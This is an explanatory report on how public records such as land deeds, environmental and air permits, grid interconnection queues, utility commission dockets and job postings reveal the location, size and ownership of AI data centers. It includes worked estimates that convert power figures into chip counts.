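# How public filings, power contracts, permits and job postings reveal hidden AI data centers

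## How a data center gets built and which records it leaves

An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that share an owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. Anyone who builds a large one has to file papers long before it opens. In December 2024, a little-known company called Groot LLC sent the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers its plans for a site in West Memphis, Arkansas. Construction Briefing reported from the filings that the 1,178-acre site would hold five data center buildings and a substation. Google confirmed its part in the project later, on September 5, 2025, according to The Daily Memphian's *Google confirms West Memphis data center*.

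AI data centers leave records because they are so large. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will occupy 875 acres, use as much electricity as Seattle, and take $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and around two years to build. A company can't supply all of this itself, so it buys land from private owners or a public authority, power from a utility and labor from contractors. It also needs permission from several regulators, most of which keep records.

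### Megawatts and chips

People who study AI want to know how many chips a data center can run, but utilities and regulators describe it by the power it draws, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip of that period, draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The figure comes from the data sheet of a complete server, so it includes the processors and memory around each chip but not the building's cooling.

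The power a data center needs from the grid can be estimated from its server power in two steps. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization estimates the size of sites in its public database, adds 14% to server power to get IT power, the electricity available to all the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts a facility's total power, which includes cooling and other building loads, at around 1.3 times its IT power. On these figures, 100,000 H100s need roughly 190 MW at the grid connection, and a site with 500 MW could run about 260,000 of them.

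A new site would hold newer chips, so analysts count in H100-equivalents. They divide the combined peak speed of all the chips in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so the same power supports more compute each year. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach the equivalent of 5 million H100s on 3.3 gigawatts (3,300 MW). At that ratio, a 500 MW site would hold about 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the number above. A power figure in a permit is therefore consistent with a wide range of compute unless the reader also knows the chip generation. The reader also has to check whether the figure covers only IT power or the whole facility.

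### From site search to switch-on

The table follows a generic 500 MW project in the United States, where most documented cases are. The steps overlap, and some projects skip one or two.

| Step | Typical records | Who holds them | Why they exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site search | Non-disclosure agreements, emails with officials, incentive offers | Cities, counties, development authorities | Competition for the project; public-records law |
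| Land | Options, deeds, company registrations, rezoning applications | County recorders, secretaries of state, planning offices | Property, company and zoning law |
| Power | Connection requests, load studies, special rates | Utilities, grid operators, utility commissions | Grid reliability; fair sharing of costs |
| Permits | Wetlands, water-quality and air permits | Army Corps, state environmental agencies | Environmental law |
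| Construction | Building permits, accessibility registrations, suppliers' disclosures | Building offices, state agencies, securities regulator | Building, disability and securities law |
| Hiring | Job postings | Employers, job boards | Recruitment |
| Switch-on | Occupancy certificates, company announcements | Building offices, the company | Building law; publicity |

A developer first asks several places whether they can offer land, water and power, and often asks them to keep the inquiry confidential. The head of the development authority in Effingham County, Georgia, told the local paper that about 75% of the companies it works with require a non-disclosure agreement during site selection. OpenAI was one of them. According to the Statesboro Herald's *How OpenAI project moved forward without public input*, the company's $20 billion campus there was not made public until July 22, 2026.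 The authority had owned the land since 2006 and the industrial zoning was long settled, so the project was announced without a public vote. Such a project doesn't generate some of the records in the table's second row, which are often the first that an outsider can find.

If the land is privately owned, the developer usually buys an option first, which gives it the right to buy the land at a set price within a set period. It can let the option lapse if it can't secure power. Even a secretive buyer has a reason to record the option or the later deed with the county, because recording protects it against rival claims to the land. Groot acquired its land in November 2024, a month before it went to the Army Corps, according to Construction Owners.

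Anyone can search these records. Mason McCallister, a realtor in Bells, Texas, saw survey markers near his home and found nothing on the county's agendas. He searched property records and mapped the companies contracting with nearby landowners, including Black Mountain, an energy and digital infrastructure group. He then found a power plant permit from a company at Black Mountain's address. In March 2026 he drove 100 miles to a town hall, where the group's chief executive confirmed to him that it was exploring a data center there, according to The Texas Tribune's *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* (2026).

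Whether the project is feasible depends on the power request. A utility treats 500 MW as a large load and studies it separately, because one customer of that size can force it to build new lines or generation. The request may stay confidential, but it tends to become public when the utility needs a regulator's approval, as happened with Meta's data center in El Paso. Texas Standard's *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso* describes testimony in which El Paso Electric told the state's utility commission that it had studied the cost of serving the site and would charge Meta the full amount. The utility said the load would exceed 100 MW and rarely fluctuate.

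Builders apply for permits next, or at the same time. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit from the Army Corps for anyone who puts fill material into waters of the United States, and the Corps must weigh the public interest before it decides. An application for a site in Little Rock, Arkansas, became public for this reason. Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026) reports that the project would fill nearly 17 acres of wetlands and more than 6,000 feet of streams. The applicant was Willowbend Capital LLC, which a local newspaper had identified as a front company for Google. States hold similar records because builders must also ask them to certify water quality. In its request to the Georgia Environmental Protection Division, GA Forest Park LLC described a data center of about 850,000 square feet on 55.85 acres, named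 the surrounding roads and gave the date of its Corps application, January 22, 2026.

Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts. Because diesel engines pollute, the operator needs an air permit and has to tell the regulator how many generators it will install and how large they are. Epoch AI counted 238 in the plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier. A developer that plans to run gas turbines on the site, as behind-the-meter power, needs an air permit for those as well.

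Records become more exact as construction approaches. Texas requires builders to register large projects so that the state can check them against its accessibility rules, and it treats false or misleading information in a registration as a violation. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for "Llano Building 2" lists a street address in Claude, Texas, a floor area of 484,954 square feet, an estimated cost of $292 million, and start and completion dates a year apart. The builder registered the project on August 21, 2025, four days before the planned start, which is too late for neighbors who want to object but early enough for people who track data center capacity.

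Securities law requires listed companies to disclose important contracts, so a supplier's filings can reveal a data center project. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies power equipment, disclosed a ten-year rental of 500 MW of equipment to an unfamiliar company called Hatchbo LLC. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* followed this up and found that officials in Arkansas, where Hatchbo had registered, had apparently received no data center permit application from it. The supplier's filing came before the permits, and nobody had confirmed who owned Hatchbo or where the equipment would go.

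Unlike the other records, job postings are not required by law. An employer publishes them because it needs electricians, technicians and managers, and it may describe the project more fully there than in its public statements. J News Network's *Behind the “Data Hall* (2026) uses hiring records and corporate disclosures to argue that Alignment Engine plans much more at a former paper mill in Chillicothe, Ohio, than the initial development it had presented at a public meeting that month. The outlet is small and local, and a posting shows what an employer hopes to do, which may be more than it has the money for.

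The start of operations leaves fewer records than any other stage. The utility's meter readings would show when a site begins running, but utilities do not normally publish one customer's consumption. Large sites also open in stages, so a single opening date can mislead. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater's first phase would start in March 2026 and that the whole site would be running by September 2027, a year and a half later. Across the sites Epoch AI had tracked, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

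### Confidential builds and secret builds

The projects described so far are confidential builds, in which a company withholds its name, its purpose or the project's size for commercial reasons and usually expects to reveal them later. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025), industry representatives and officials say that companies want to keep promising sites from competitors and to settle a design before the public starts guessing about it. Hawkins (2026), in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, found secrecy agreements in a Louisiana deal and describes them as a tactic used around the country. Officials in Rosemount, Minnesota, called Meta's data center "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year.

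A secret build is a project whose existence or purpose a state or company tries to hide indefinitely. A confidential builder, by contrast, wants a grid connection, permits that will survive a lawsuit and often a tax break, so it has good reason to file broadly accurate papers under an unfamiliar name. A government hiding a site from other governments could exempt it from the permits, power it from a military plant or describe it as something else. Finding many confidential builds is therefore weak evidence that anyone would find a secret one. The known cases are also a skewed sample because they exclude the builders who hid most successfully.

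Larger data centers are harder to hide, even for a state. Epoch AI argues that a gigawatt site would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was, because it would have thousands of workers and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about 6 MW, and could link many such clusters together. Both claims may be right, since they concern sites of very different sizes.

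### What an investigator wants to know

An investigator wants to know whether a project exists, where it is, when it will run, how big it is, and who owns or uses it, but rarely learns all of this at once. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city's development corporation signed a non-disclosure agreement with a shell company on December 1, 2023, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers*. In November 2024 the city council created a special tax district for the project. The agenda and minutes of that meeting do not mention a data center, but the agreement does, so a resident who opened it would have learned that the project existed and where it was. In February 2025 a state incentive deal gave the project's size as $837 million over several years and listed the company under an alias. Bloomberg (2025) saw those documents,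 but got Meta's name in April from a person familiar with the matter. The state's development agency officially announced the project on November 12 in WEDC's *Meta, state and local officials announce $1 billion data center investment* (2025).

A data center's size is easy to get wrong early on. WREG, a local television station, reported that city officials in West Memphis said the unnamed company was asking for 10 MW. Epoch AI estimated 147 MW for a single building at Abilene, so 10 MW is very unlikely to have been the final figure for the five-building West Memphis campus. Published costs for the West Memphis project range from $1 billion to $10 billion.

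Four measures describe how reliable a kind of record is. *Lead time* is the interval between a record's appearance and the start of construction or operation. In Beaver Dam, the tax agreement came a year before the announcement, but this is a related, different interval because a project can break ground before its owner announces it.

A *false positive* is a record that points to a project that is never built or turns out to be something else. Early records probably produce the most false positives, because a company may approach several towns about one data center. Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an agreement with the same shell company as Beaver Dam in February 2024 and announced a $1.6 billion proposal in July 2025; the mayor put it on hold two months later. Partial errors are also common. The developer Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as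 few as three or four, so the first plans showed the right site but overstated its size.

*Coverage* is the share of all existing AI compute, or of all sites, that a search has found. It is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what the search missed. Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the compute in its database with the number of AI chips sold worldwide. The estimate is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, up from about 15% in November 2025, when the database launched with 13 American sites. The remaining compute is not necessarily hidden, because the database prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and misses many below 100 MW.

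*Attribution* means establishing who owns a site, who uses it and for what, and it often requires combining records from different places. KCUR (2025), a Kansas City radio station, found that one of Groot's two officers, Michael Montfort, had also registered the company that applied to build a data center in Indianapolis. WFYI's *Previously unnamed company behind proposed Indy data center named in new documents* (2025) had reported on July 1 that Google was behind that project. Someone who connected these facts could have tied Groot to Google with some confidence two months before Google confirmed it. It is harder to establish who uses a site than who owns it, because AI companies rent much of their compute and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret.

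How much each measure matters depends on who is asking. Residents such as McCallister worry about water, noise and electricity bills at one site, and they need lead time most. Investors care about timing and size. Hunterbrook Media has an affiliated investment fund, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data center activity for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Rival states want to know how much compute the other side has and what it is for. Anyone checking an agreement to limit AI development would need high coverage above all, because a single missed large site could be the one that breaks the agreement.

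## Grid connection requests and power contracts

Developers sometimes ask a utility for power before they own the land, so anyone who could read those requests would learn of many large data centers years before they opened. But the public mostly sees regional totals, and occasionally a detailed document when a regulator has to approve a contract, a power plant or a new power line.

### How a large load gets connected

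Texas is a good place to follow the process because it has received many grid connection requests and has been rewriting its rules in public. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) describes a special procedure for customers with a peak demand of 75 MW or more at one site.

The developer takes its request to the local utility, which studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and what it would have to build if they can't. ERCOT then reviews the studies. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site about the Texas rules, puts the fee for a study at $14,000. Under a rule that state regulators proposed, the developer would have to sign an interconnection agreement within 30 days of the study's end and pay a non-refundable $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW project. The utility then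 builds the connection, and the site can start drawing power once ERCOT approves it.

Requesting a grid connection costs much less than committing to one, so a developer with no customer can file requests in several places and decide later. The Texas legislature tried to discourage this in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Applicants now have to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*).

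ERCOT has also begun to study projects in groups, and its first group study, Batch Zero, sorts them by how far along they are. "Base load" keeps its place without further study. "Studied load" may get all the power it requested, get part of it or have to wait for a later batch, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). "Excluded load" has to wait. A project's class would help an investigator tell serious projects from speculative ones, but outsiders have only the totals. ERCOT sent the classifications to the utilities that had submitted the projects, as its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) shows.

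Power plants also queue for grid connections, and the public can track their requests much more closely than those of data centers. Since 2003, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has required grid operators to post each plant's request with its size, county, connection point and expected date. FERC has no such rule for customers. States regulate the sale of power to end users, and they generally let utilities keep information about individual customers confidential.

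The federal government also publishes a list of the power plants that get built. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) uses it to compare how much generation three grid operators added each year as a share of their peak demand. Nobody could do the same for data centers, because they have no comparable official list.

### What grid operators and utilities publish

ERCOT publishes its load queue as slides. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) divides the queue by status, size, project type, zone, utility, and the dates when customers applied and hope to start. ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers into "other" to protect their data, which hides the projects that would be easiest to identify, such as a single huge one in a small utility's territory. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous website,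 has compiled 30 of these slide decks into a dataset. The dataset shows how the queue has grown since 2022, but it can't be used to locate individual data centers.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 central states and Manitoba, publishes more about individual sites. A utility that has to connect a new load quickly can ask MISO for an expedited project review, and MISO posts slides on the results. One set (MISO, 2025) describes a 20 MW data center load at an existing substation called HUC Plant 2, expected to start on November 30, 2026. MISO does not name the customer, but someone with a map could find the substation and look for construction nearby.

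Legalectric's *MISO*, a blog post on data center load growth, identifies two new loads of 1,000 MW each in slides of this kind, one on either side of the Mississippi near St. Louis, but the blogger couldn't tell what they were for. Few customers other than data centers ask for that much power at one site, so these are good leads, though a large factory or a cluster of smaller customers could also explain them. The slides are also becoming more useful. MISO's expedited reviews for 2026 cover 26.4 GW of large loads, up from 9.7 GW in 2025, though 8.6 GW of the 2026 total was still only proposed in August, according to MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026).

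PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for an area stretching from Chicago to the East Coast, started a Large Load Registry on October 12, 2026. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The registry could become the best list of large data centers in the region, because PJM wants it to include existing sites as well as new ones. However, it is a planning tool for PJM, and utilities' reports to a grid operator don't have to be public. PJM does publish forecasts, and The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) cites one in which data centers account for 30 of the 32 GW of peak load growth between 2024 and 2030.

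Utilities mostly report totals to investors. According to Energy Central, Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, had 28 large loads under contract in early 2026, totaling 11 GW. The average of almost 400 MW shows that these sites are big, but not where they are. Contracts are much better evidence than requests, so it would be useful if more utilities reported the two separately.

### How much of the queue is real

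In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of large loads seeking a grid connection, roughly 90% of them data centers, according to its *Assessing The Grid* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 GW, as reported in E&E News' *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, then more than doubled by June.

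Grid officials don't expect all of this load to arrive. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that many developers have no customer yet and routinely submit projects at several sites. Applying at more sites improves a developer's chance of getting at least one approval. The new Texas rule on duplicates covers only requests within the state, so it wouldn't catch a developer that also submitted the same data center in Ohio and Virginia.

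People estimating how many data center connection requests will lead to completed projects often use the completion rate for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* series found that 13% of the generating capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. Even a signed connection agreement doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. In MISO's region, plants totaling 86 GW have agreements but remain unbuilt, with delays reported for half of that capacity.

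The completion rate for data centers could be higher or lower than 13%. Power plant developers often withdraw when a study shows that they would have to pay for expensive upgrades, whereas a company racing to train AI models may be willing to pay. But a developer can also request power for the same data center in several states and build it only once, which would lower the rate. Some developers may withdraw a request and use their own generators instead, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean that the project was cancelled. The boom in data center requests is too recent for anyone to have measured their completion rate as Berkeley Lab did for power plants.

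Batch Zero still allows a rough calculation. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives ERCOT's provisional totals from September as 66.4 GW of base load, 127.9 GW of studied load and 302.2 GW excluded. These add up to 496.5 GW, so they can't be a breakdown of the 474 GW in the June queue, but the two figures are close enough for an illustration.

The calculation needs two discounts, one for projects that fail and one for approved power that customers don't use. Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* assumes that 55.4% of projects succeed. ERCOT's March update lists 9,042 MW of large loads with approval to energize, but the highest demand it had observed from each load in a month added up to only 3,883 MW, or 43% of the approved amount.

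| Step | Remaining power |
|---|---|
| All projects sorted in September | 496.5 GW |
| Leave out excluded load | 194.3 GW |
| Assume that 55.4% succeeds | 108 GW |
| Assume that customers use 43% of that | 46 GW |

On these assumptions, Texas should expect between 46 and 108 GW, or 9% to 22% of what developers submitted. The lower figure is probably too low for the long run, because data centers fill up gradually and some of the approved sites hadn't opened. The two discounts may also overlap, if Ascend's rate already accounts for customers who use less than they requested. The upper figure could be too high, because projects that have been studied may receive only part of the power they requested. Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, told state lawmakers that large projects would add at least 65 GW of new demand by 2032, which is inside the range.

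ERCOT's own forecasts have needed large corrections too. In April, utilities reported a total load of 208 GW for 2030, based on contracts and letters from company officers, and ERCOT reduced it to 138 GW. In June, state regulators directed ERCOT to base its adjusted forecast on the projects that qualify as base load in Batch Zero, rather than on an estimate of how much past requests had delivered (ERCOT, 2026). This should make the forecast easier to check later, because it ties the forecast to specific projects that have met specific conditions.

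An average like this is much more useful for a whole state than for one site. Applied to a 500 MW request, it gives about 45 to 110 MW, but the developer will either build a large data center or build nothing. To find out which, an investigator has to look for evidence of commitment, such as a signed contract, a deposit or a power plant under construction.

### Commission dockets, contracts and tariffs

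When a utility asks a state utility commission to approve something, the commission keeps a docket, or public case file. For a data center, the utility usually needs approval for a contract or for the equipment to serve the site. The commission has to decide whether other customers will pay for it, so the utility must explain the project in some detail. El Paso Electric's testimony about Meta came from such a case.

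Meta's much larger site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, left a longer paper trail. On October 30, 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power plants, with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, to serve a single customer in the north of the state. Meta announced its $10 billion data center about five weeks later. Until then, anyone reading the docket could have learned that an enormous customer was coming, and roughly where it would be and how much power it would need. The commission approved the plants in August 2025.

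Entergy kept the contract with its customer confidential, so the public couldn't check the price or the full terms. Groups that joined the case could see more if they signed confidentiality agreements, but then couldn't publish what they read. The argument over who would bear the cost if Meta left early therefore took place partly in private.

A separate record, from MISO's fast track for power plants that a region needs urgently, showed the size of the load. Each applicant has to identify the new load or power shortage that its plant would address. S&P Global found a 1.64 GW Entergy plant in Richland Parish on MISO's published list, with a proposed start date of August 4, 2028. The plant was listed as serving a hyperscale (very large) data center that needed more than 2.00 to 2.25 GW. At the ratio that Epoch AI expects for Fairwater, 2 GW would support about 3 million H100-equivalents. Generator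 records are public and customer records mostly are not, so a new power plant can reveal the data center it is meant to serve. The lead time was also long, because Entergy had opened the docket almost four years before the plant's planned start.

Many large customers negotiate their own terms with a utility in what regulators call a special contract. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes agreements in which the customer promises a minimum amount of revenue, makes up any shortfall and pays a fee if it leaves. The customer may also have to post financial security equal to the expected cost of its energy over the first term of service, often ten years. A company that has put up that much money is very likely to build, but the utility often asks the commission to keep the amount confidential.

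A large-load tariff sets standard terms for every customer above a certain size. The tariff is public but doesn't identify customers. Developers' responses to it can still show how much of the requested power was speculative. AEP Ohio's tariff, which state regulators approved in July 2025, makes new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The utility's list of proposed data centers then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing projects may have moved to other states, but the drop suggests that developers were unwilling to commit to paying for more than half of the power they had requested.

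Utilities also file resource plans, which forecast demand and propose new power plants to meet it. These plans are useful for spotting a regional surge in demand early, but they rarely tie new capacity to specific sites. Georgia Power recently asked its state commission for between 2 and 6 GW of new capacity, according to Energy Central. The range is so wide that the utility itself may not know how many prospective customers will connect.

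Power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a power plant's output, are easy to find because companies often announce them, but they are of limited help in locating data centers. McEntush explains that Amazon's agreements were often purely financial, and that the company didn't always have to show that the electricity could reach its buildings. A contract with a wind farm in West Texas may therefore be evidence that a company wants power, but not that it has a data center nearby.

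A power contract reveals more about a data center's location when the buyer is next to the plant. Amazon bought a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the plant's owner, Talen, asked FERC for permission to send it more power directly. Other utilities objected that the campus would avoid its share of grid costs. FERC refused, and the companies restructured the deal so that Amazon pays for delivery like any other customer. The dispute gave outsiders a federal case file on the private deal, which probably would not exist if Amazon had bought ordinary grid power from the start.

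### What on-site generation removes from the record

Behind-the-meter power makes a data center look smaller in grid records or removes it from them. If a 500 MW data center has 450 MW of its own turbines, a record that counts only the power it draws from the grid would show a 50 MW customer. PJM has asked FERC to let it limit how much on-site generation can be subtracted to 50 MW per retail customer, with some exemptions, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). If FERC agrees, PJM would count at least 450 MW for the data center in this example.

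A data center with no grid connection is harder to find. ERCOT notes that such sites would generally fall outside its interconnection process, though they may still have to register with the state's utility commission. They would not be counted in the 474 GW. An investigator would need other evidence to find them, such as a gas supply contract or the air permit for the turbines.

Data centers that share a site with an existing power plant are easier to find because they take electricity that other customers had been relying on. For this reason, CyrusOne's 760 MW campus next to a gas plant in Freestone County, Texas, needed approval from the state commission. The commission approved it in May 2026 on the condition that the campus could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. It set the same condition for two Crusoe data centers beside a wind farm in Armstrong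 County. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, told a Texas House committee that one such arrangement applies only where the power plant existed before September 1, 2025. A developer that builds new turbines along with its data center might therefore leave no comparable public decision.

This gap matters more as the wait for a connection grows. Kern argues that the Texas projects going ahead are those with their own power and a customer, such as Chevron's off-grid plant for Microsoft. If he is right, the load queue includes hundreds of gigawatts that developers will never build and omits some of the projects most likely to open. Subtracting the projects that won't be built wouldn't correct the total, because the omitted projects would still be missing.

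### Federal rules and mandatory reporting

The federal government is trying to make the connection process more consistent. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. FERC (2026) suggested that the rules cover new commercial or industrial customers with a peak load of at least 50 MW at a single site. That much power could run about 26,000 H100s, or roughly 75,000 H100-equivalents of newer chips at the Fairwater ratio. The 6 MW clusters that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide would fall far below that threshold.

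The part of the orders most useful to investigators concerns costs. FERC is worried that it is hard to see which upgrades a grid operator has assigned to which customers. *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that FERC suggested publishing this information in one searchable place. A list of upgrades would often identify a substation, which would narrow the search for a site to a few square miles. MISO has proposed a public dashboard and New York's grid operator has proposed posting summaries of upgrades, but either could still leave out the customer's name.

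All six operators filed these proposals in November, but none are in force yet. PJM wants several of its changes to start on March 16, 2027. FERC may not accept the proposals as written. On October 9 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for large loads, partly because the plan intruded on state authority, but it did not reject the plan's registry (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

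The orders also leave out a large part of the country. They apply only to the six regional operators, and FERC only encourages other utilities to follow, as RMI, an energy research group, points out. They don't cover Southern Company's utilities, nor do they cover ERCOT, because Texas regulates its own grid. Even within the six regions, FERC leaves retail service to the states, so a state commission can still seal a data center's contract.

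Companies in Texas disclosed much more once they risked losing access to the grid. By June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a state survey on their use of resources, according to McEntush. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in ERCOT's queue. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. By November 5, 93% of companies had answered ERCOT's requests.

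The audit also covered on-site generation and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The responses would probably be the best data on planned data centers in any American state, but the full findings are not public. ERCOT has to send the utility commission two reports by December 10, 2026, one on which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and one on community impacts. The commission's staff has also drafted a standard contract that would require large customers to disclose their water and energy use and would let regulators audit them.

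Reporting to the national government is less developed. The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, publishes a record of each sizable power plant but not yet one of each data center. In early 2024, it tried something similar with an emergency survey that required cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A trade association and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. It has since turned to surveying data centers. If it publishes only state or national totals, the survey will improve estimates of the industry's power use but won't help anyone find a site.

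Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use, water use and other measures to a European database. That is enough power for about 340 H100s, so the rule covers far smaller sites than FERC's. But the public database gives totals for each country, and the European Commission keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection don't have to report.

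## Air, water and building permits

A data center that generates its own electricity may not appear in grid records, but it normally needs an air permit, as do most data centers with backup generators. Air permits therefore probably cover more large U.S. data centers than any other public record, although an investigator has to collect them state by state.

### How air permits work

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a source of pollution above a certain size. State agencies issue most of these permits, and a few counties issue their own. The agency has to know how much the equipment could emit in a year, so the applicant must state the number and size of the engines and the hours they may run.

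A large data center can't easily avoid this, as a rough calculation shows. The average backup generator at Virginia's data centers is rated at 2.5 MW, according to Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*. Federal standards allow a large emergency diesel engine to emit about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. Regulators have traditionally assumed that such a generator might run 500 hours a year, so its annual emissions would be 2,500 kW × 500 hours × 6.4 grams, or almost 9 US tons. A dozen of them could emit more than 100 tons a year, which in many areas makes a site a "major source."

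A major source faces a long review with a public comment period, so developers try to stay below the threshold, often by accepting a limit on running hours. With a limit of 100 hours, the same site could have 56 generators and still emit less than 100 tons. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* examined 38 Texas data centers with minor permits and found that more than half had estimated their emissions at just below the level that requires public input. One near San Antonio got permission to emit 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the threshold of 100. An emissions total is therefore weak evidence of a site's size unless the reader also knows the limit on running hours. Actual running time is much lower than the limit. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026), an investigation of 14 Amazon data centers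 in Oregon, puts maintenance runs at about 12 hours a year.

Gas turbines that supply a site's everyday power run for thousands of hours, so they can emit much more than backup generators. The Environmental Integrity Project counted 74 gas plants that developers plan to connect directly to data centers in *The Power Behind AI* (2026). A major source also needs an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act, which collects all of the site's air pollution rules in one document. Federal rules let a new source apply for this permit up to a year after opening, so the most detailed air permit for a site can also come last.

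### What an application contains

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, appears in the state's files as the Longhorn Data Center. In August 2025 an environmental consultant sent the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) the forms to change the owner's name on the site's draft operating permit (Meszaros, 2025, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*). The forms give turn-by-turn directions from Abilene to the entrance road and coordinates precise enough to pick out a single building. The applicant described its main business as "electricity generation for data center."

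Ownership had passed on June 24, 2025, from Abilene DC 1, LLC to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Few outsiders would recognize either name, but the new owner's contact had an email address at Crusoe, the site's developer, and a Crusoe employee signed the forms. The forms cover the owner and operator of the equipment but not the tenant who will use the computers, so an investigator would have needed other evidence to connect the site with OpenAI.

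The file also lists each generator with the number of the earlier permit that allowed it, which an investigator can use to find the site's other files. The first six generators are 3 MW Caterpillar units, followed by a series of 2 MW units. The file includes correspondence too, which shows that the state's reviewer sent out a draft permit in May 2025 and asked for the new owner's paperwork in July.

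Applications for turbines describe the main power supply in similar detail. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reported in January 2025 that Crusoe's consultant had applied to run ten turbines at Abilene, with a combined capacity of 360.5 MW and a cost of up to $500 million. A later TCEQ summary lists five of them as 34.1 MW General Electric machines, which leaves about 38 MW for each of the others. Epoch AI has also found blueprints and the planned number of buildings in such documents. Applications can also show schedules. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* cites one for the planned 2027 start of the site's next turbines.

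The applicant isn't always the data center's owner. VoltaGrid, which supplies power equipment, applied for a permit for engines to serve a data center at 299 Farm to Market 604 in Abilene, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. A search for only the names of known data center companies could miss that file, so it is safer to also search by address or type of equipment.

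### Estimating a site's power from its generators

Operators usually buy enough backup generators to carry the whole site when the grid fails, so the total capacity is a clue to the site's power demand. A simple estimate is:

site power = number of generators × rating × share that are not spares

Suppose a permit lists 100 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 250 MW in all. Operators keep spare generators in case others fail to start or are under repair, but the permit may not show how many are spares. The table uses the earlier figure of 190 MW for 100,000 H100s.

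| Assumption about spares | Site power | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 250 MW | 130,000 |
| One generator in five is a spare | 200 MW | 105,000 |
| Half are spares | 125 MW | 66,000 |

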